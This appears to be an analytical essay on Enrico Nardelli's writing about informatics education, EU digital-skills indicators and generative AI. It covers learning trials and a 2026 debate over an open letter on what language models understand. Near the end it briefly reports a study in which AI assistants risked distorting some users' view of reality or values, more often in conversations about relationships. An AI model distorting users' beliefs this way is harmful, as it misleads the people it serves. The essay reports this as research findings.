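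The group stated that the scientific principles of informatics are the basis for digital competence, which is recognisably Nardelli's view. It did not follow him on other points. Developing computational thinking is one of the main goals, and the advice is meant to work whether a school teaches informatics as its own subject, within other subjects or in a lunchtime club. This was probably unavoidable in a document for teachers in every member state. Because the guidelines are non-binding, they can help a teacher who already has time for informatics but cannot require schools to provide that time.

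### Measuring informatics competence

While the group was working, McGettrick, Caspersen, Judith Gal-Ezer and Nardelli argued that the EU was measuring the wrong thing. The EU's Digital Economy and Society Index compares countries' progress and influences government spending. The part on people's skills comes from a survey that asks people aged 16 to 74 what they have done online or with software in the past three or 12 months.

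The survey covers five areas: information, communication, content creation, safety and problem solving. According to McGettrick and colleagues, one activity in an area counts as basic skill and two or more count as above basic. A person has to be above basic in all five areas to be above basic overall.

A person can get the top rating without knowing what an algorithm is. It is enough to have read the news and looked up a product online, sent an email and an instant message, used a word processor and copied a file, refused cookies and location tracking, and installed an app and used online banking. Half the weight in this part of the index goes to the share of people with at least basic skill in content creation, and a person who has copied one file counts as having that skill.

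The four authors also found that the survey covered only 12 of the 21 competences in DigComp, the EU's framework of digital skills. They wanted a separate indicator of informatics competence, with a common test like those the OECD's PISA programme uses for mathematics and reading.

Their criticism of the index is convincing, and they could have added that the survey records whether people did something, not whether they did it well. Their argument that Europe needs wider knowledge of informatics to be competitive is less convincing, because they gave no evidence that countries whose citizens know more informatics do better economically. They also offered no sample questions for the test, which would cost far more than adding questions to a household survey.

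They cited the April 2023 proposal in support, because in it the Commission had promised to develop informatics competence indicators. The Council had already dropped that promise from the version it adopted in November 2023, a year before their article appeared. They also wanted DigComp to keep to the everyday use of devices and leave out programming. DigComp 3.0, published in December 2025, instead gives more weight to computational thinking.

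## How he came to write on AI, and what he argues, 2018 to 2026

Nardelli's articles on AI grew out of the newspaper columns he wrote in 2018 on coding and informatics in schools. He usually publishes them first in Italian in the online magazine StartMAG, then in Italian and English on his blog, Link and Think. He writes for people outside the field and often ends by asking readers what they think.

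In 2019 he signed the Vienna Manifesto, the founding text of digital humanism, a movement to shape digital technology according to human values and needs. The manifesto calls for people to keep making the decisions that can affect human rights, and for schools to teach informatics and its social effects as early as possible. Whether people or machines should make decisions became a main theme of his writing on AI.

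He gave his reasons in 2022, in a chapter called "The Unbearable Disembodiedness of Cognitive Machines" and in a book, *La rivoluzione informatica* ("The Informatics Revolution"). He calls any computing system a cognitive machine, since all of them do some of the logical work that people do with their minds. In the chapter, he argued that the intelligence of such machines has no body and is therefore different in kind from ours. In *Artificial or mechanical, that's the question*, Nardelli (2024) explained why this difference matters. People know the physical world through their bodies, which also give them something in common, and their emotions let them form relationships. A machine has no body or emotions, so it decides by logic alone, without taking into account what people are like. He concluded that handing public decisions to machines is undemocratic, because the common good can emerge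 only from democratic debate.

The argument about who should decide is a good one, but it doesn't really depend on the thesis about embodiment. A committee of human experts who consulted nobody would be just as undemocratic as a machine, and giving the machine a body would not make it more democratic.

In November 2018 Nardelli and an international group of experts wrote in a report on source code that programs are a new form of knowledge. Unlike a book, a program can act on what it contains when a computer runs it. He has compared cognitive machines to cars, which do for our legs what computers do for our brains. At a conference in 2020 he argued that AI is one of the oldest parts of informatics, and that the excitement about it was finally showing people why informatics matters. This is true, and it also helped his campaign for teaching informatics in schools.

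### Children, and the word "intelligence"

Nardelli published his first article on generative AI in March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT. In it he wrote that letting children use such tools before their minds have fully developed would impair their cognitive growth. He quoted that sentence in *Generative AI and learning* (Nardelli, 2026) and stood by it. He reasons that an adult can check an answer against what they already know, while a pupil is still acquiring the knowledge needed to check it.

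Nardelli gave more specific advice on AI in education in November 2023. He thought that master's students could usefully criticise texts written by AI, and that teachers could use it to draft exercises and presentations as long as they checked the results. He thought pupils should not use it unsupervised for schoolwork. He found it odd to suggest that they use it to mark their homework at home, since they might as well let it write the homework too, and the weakest pupils would be the least able to spot its mistakes. He recommended using the tools together in class and discussing the results rather than relying on a ban, because pupils have smartphones anyway.

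Part of his worry came from experience with earlier technology. In *Digital Tools and Learning*, Nardelli (2026) reported US Senate testimony by the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath, who had found that pupils with more daily screen exposure score lower in reading, mathematics and science. Nardelli acknowledged that correlation is not causation, but wrote that it was hard to identify any cause other than the spread of digital technology in schools. Other possible causes include the hours teenagers spend on their phones outside school.

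In 2023 he also warned that because these systems use our language, we project onto their words a meaning that is only in us. In his 2024 article on "mechanical" intelligence, he extended this concern to the term "artificial intelligence". He argued that an artificial heart is made of different material from a natural one but does the same job, so people expect artificial intelligence to do the same job as human intelligence. He preferred "mechanical intelligence", though he knew that a term in use for 70 years would be hard to replace. He also found "machine intelligence", which Alan Turing used, acceptable.

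The new name also has a problem, because it suits ordinary programs better than large language models (neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next, the basis of most generative AI). Nardelli chose "mechanical" partly because such machines work on a purely logical and rational level, but his main complaint about large language models is that they work by statistics and often reason badly.

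### Lowering expectations

By the autumn of 2025 he was writing mostly about business. In *The slop of generative AI*, Nardelli (2025) described a consulting firm that had to refund part of its fee for a government report containing invented citations. He also cited a survey of 1,150 American workers, 40% of whom had received practically unusable AI-generated work in the previous month. Someone else then has to repair the work, and colleagues lose trust in the sender. He advised readers to master a subject first, because only then can generative AI improve their work in it.

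In the same article he cited an MIT report as finding that 95% of companies see no return on their investment in generative AI. A few months later he said it was 95% of pilot projects. The second claim is much weaker, since a company can abandon many pilots and still profit from one.

In February 2026 Nardelli gave four reasons to expect less:

- Large language models are not the way to artificial general intelligence, a machine as versatile as a person. He cited Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, who said that the models generalise much less well than people.
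- They invent things in 15% to 25% of cases, and unlike a new employee they can't learn from their mistakes.
- They do routine tasks well but are not reliable enough at expert level to make companies more productive.
- After $600 billion of investment there was still no viable business model. He quoted the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would effectively perform only about 5% of tasks by 2035.

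He added that the tools are extremely useful for routine work in fields people have already mastered, because people can then correct the tools' errors. He expected steady improvement, but thought major leaps would require combining language models with symbolic systems, which work with explicit rules and concepts. He thought nobody knew when this would happen.

His article on software developers followed within weeks. Nardelli pointed out that in 2023 technology executives had predicted that AI would replace most programmers by 2025, which had not happened. He cited Stanford research that put the average productivity gain at 10% to 20%, with the largest gains on new, simple projects and much smaller ones on old, complex systems. A report by the security company Veracode had found at least one serious vulnerability in 45% of AI-generated code.

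One of his arguments is weak. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of new code that programmers deleted within two weeks rose from 3.05% to 5.67%. Nardelli called this very nearly a smoking gun, arguing that AI was the only significant technological or organisational change in those years. But those years also included a pandemic, a shift to working from home and, by his own account, mass layoffs.

In *The Wonders of Generative Artificial Intelligence?*, Nardelli (2026) described an eight-month study of workers using AI tools at an American technology company with about 200 employees. Designers and product managers had begun writing code with AI, which engineers then had to review, and people started small tasks during lunch and meetings. The study covers only one company, but it gives a plausible reason why individuals can feel faster while the firm gains little.

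### What the trials on learning measured

When Nardelli returned to the subject of children and learning in June 2026, he had experiments to cite, including a trial by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. He had learned of the trial only in May, when Giacomo Tesio quoted Anthropic's summary of it on the Nexa mailing list. Junio Caselli (2026) copied their exchange into *La responsabilità sociale*. Nardelli likened Anthropic to an innkeeper admitting that his wine can do harm.

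The 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, had to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the correct code, and half worked without one. A few minutes later, they took a quiz on the concepts they had just used. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer needs to check what an AI has written.

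In the AI group, engineers who scored below 40% had handed over most or all of the work, while those who scored above 67% had written code themselves and asked the AI to assess it or explain how something worked. Nardelli noted that the researchers did not claim these habits caused the scores. Weaker engineers may have delegated more.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports the mathematics trial. About a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school practised with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers, or without AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hint version did about as well.

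Both trials support the claim that people who get complete answers while learning something learn less of it, which is narrower than the claim Nardelli made in 2023. Neither trial measured cognitive development. One tested adults within minutes, and the other tested teenagers on the mathematics they had just practised, so they provide no evidence of permanent harm or of any effect on young children. The Anthropic result also suggests that being a beginner matters more than age, because those engineers were adults who were new to the library, and they still learned less. This fits Nardelli's advice to master a subject first better than it fits his warning about children.

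His other evidence is mixed. In one experiment, 91 university students studied an unfamiliar topic with either generative AI or a search engine, and those with AI reported less effort and produced weaker arguments. He also described two surveys, of 319 office workers and of 666 people in the United Kingdom, as experimental. These surveys cannot establish that using AI weakens critical thinking, because people who already think less critically may be more willing to use it.

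Nardelli took account of the hint version in 2026, when he wrote that pupils should have access only to tools constrained in this way, though he thought this limit impossible to enforce at home and expected it to make more work for teachers. He also pointed out that a journal had retracted a much-discussed analysis of 51 articles that had found large benefits from AI in learning. His call for caution is reasonable while so little is known, but the 2023 sentence stated the harm as a fact.

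### The open letter of May 2026

On 7 May 2026 Juan Carlos De Martin (2026) told the Nexa list about an open letter to society, *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* ("A realistic view of artificial intelligence"), and named Nardelli as one of its promoters. Another promoter, Walter Quattrociocchi, professor of data science at La Sapienza, presented the letter with Nardelli at the Chamber of Deputies, according to Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Understanding AI, without illusions* (2026). Nardelli told the list that several dozen colleagues had signed by then.

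The letter's signatories acknowledge that generative AI has produced impressive and unexpected results, but deny that the systems understand in the human sense. They argue that the systems combine patterns learned from data when they seem to reason, and produce the statistically best fit to the context when they seem to know something, with no direct access to the world and no independent means of checking. In the signatories' view, the systems are very good at reorganising information already in their data, but do not build models of the world as people do. They invited university informatics departments to help explain this to the public.

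Giuseppe Attardi (2026), an Italian specialist in language processing, refused to sign. He argued that nobody has defined "understanding in the human sense", so it means little to say that a machine lacks it, and that a system should be judged by whether it can do the task. He also objected to asking a whole scientific community to spread one contested interpretation, and wanted it to concentrate on research, with a European centre for AI modelled on CERN.

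Nardelli replied that he was imposing nothing and that Attardi was free to disagree. He argued that one can come to understand mathematics from text alone, because it needs no physical support, but that in the rest of science claims must be tested against reality. He added that a simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet. He wrote that someone who had read every novel in the world but never felt love or sadness would understand nothing about people, and that this is why therapy chatbots are the most dangerous application.

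In this reply he explains what he means by understanding, but he doesn't provide a test for it. If understanding sadness requires having felt it, by definition no machine without feelings can understand it, whatever it does. If he means that chatbots give bad advice to sad people, one can measure that, and the answer may change from one model to the next.

Attardi also objected that models do more than rearrange their data. He cited AI solutions to open mathematical problems and a paper in which the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude had solved a problem for him. Nardelli dismissed Knuth's paper as an opinion and asked for extensive, robust and reproducible experimental evidence. That was unfair to Knuth, who had set out the steps that led to the solution, so that others could check them. Nardelli was also applying a stricter standard than he had applied to his own claim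 about children.

Attardi then cited work in which Anthropic trained a second model to put a first model's internal activity into words. When the first model wrote rhyming verse, it settled on a rhyme well before the end of the line. Predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) is therefore a correct description of the output, but making each prediction can involve planning ahead. Nardelli answered that "the sense of words" is an expression for human beings to use, but that doesn't explain the experiment.

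Guido Vetere, another member of the list, argued that the letter described language models, but that people use larger systems built around them. If someone asks Claude about tomorrow's weather in Paris, software fetches a forecast from a weather service, and the language model only words the answer. Nardelli replied that such platforms are based on language models, which remain next-token predictors whatever is added to them. Vetere compared this to saying that cars are wheels because they move on wheels.

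Silvia Crafa asked whether the decision to consult the weather service was itself a matter of probability. She had a point, since in many systems the language model writes the request token by token. But the forecast comes from outside the training data. Vetere was right that the letter's sentence about access to the world and means of checking no longer fitted the products people were using.

Catastrophic risk and AI law are not main subjects of Nardelli's articles. In the same discussion he wrote that AI would bring neither a new golden age nor the end of the world, but he gave no argument against the possibility of a catastrophe. He wrote that the real challenge was social, and pointed to an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with AI assistants, which looked for cases where the assistant risked distorting the user's view of reality or values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one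 in a thousand conversations, but they were more common in conversations about relationships, and the problem was growing. His clearest request on law came in November 2023, when he asked for public bodies to monitor and regulate the AI tools used in schools, including their training data, security and biases.

### His expectations and the results of late 2026

A recent result in mathematics counts against the letter. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Claude had helped to find it. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Nobody had proved the hypothesis in 167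 years, so the training data did not contain a proof for a model to reorganise.

Because Nardelli makes an exception for mathematics, the result doesn't refute his wider view. A proof about primes doesn't show whether a machine understands grief. He can also point out that Lean is a symbolic system, so the result came from the kind of combination he had said major leaps would need. But in February he had thought it far from clear when such a leap would happen, and it took nine months. Alpöge was an expert guiding a tool in his own field, as Nardelli recommends, yet by Alpöge's own account Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

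His estimate of modest gains looks out of date in software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how one engineer, supervising Claude, moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. Nardelli expected AI to help least with large existing systems like this one, though translation is easier than most work on them because the old program shows exactly what the new one must do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides broader evidence. In March 2025 the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026 the figure was up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

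These results weaken the evidence he used, most of which described the tools of 2024 and 2025, but they do not prove that companies need fewer programmers or that nobody has to review the code. The 2.5% success rate he cited from the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI agents on paid freelance jobs, also describes older tools. He called it an average for the leading systems, but it was the best agent's score when the index came out in October 2025.

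His forecast about students has held up better. In early 2026 he warned that companies were hiring fewer beginners and that enrolment in informatics degrees would probably fall as a result. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that undergraduate enrolment in computing in the United States fell by more than 12% that autumn. It had fallen by 18% over two years, so the decline had already begun when he wrote.
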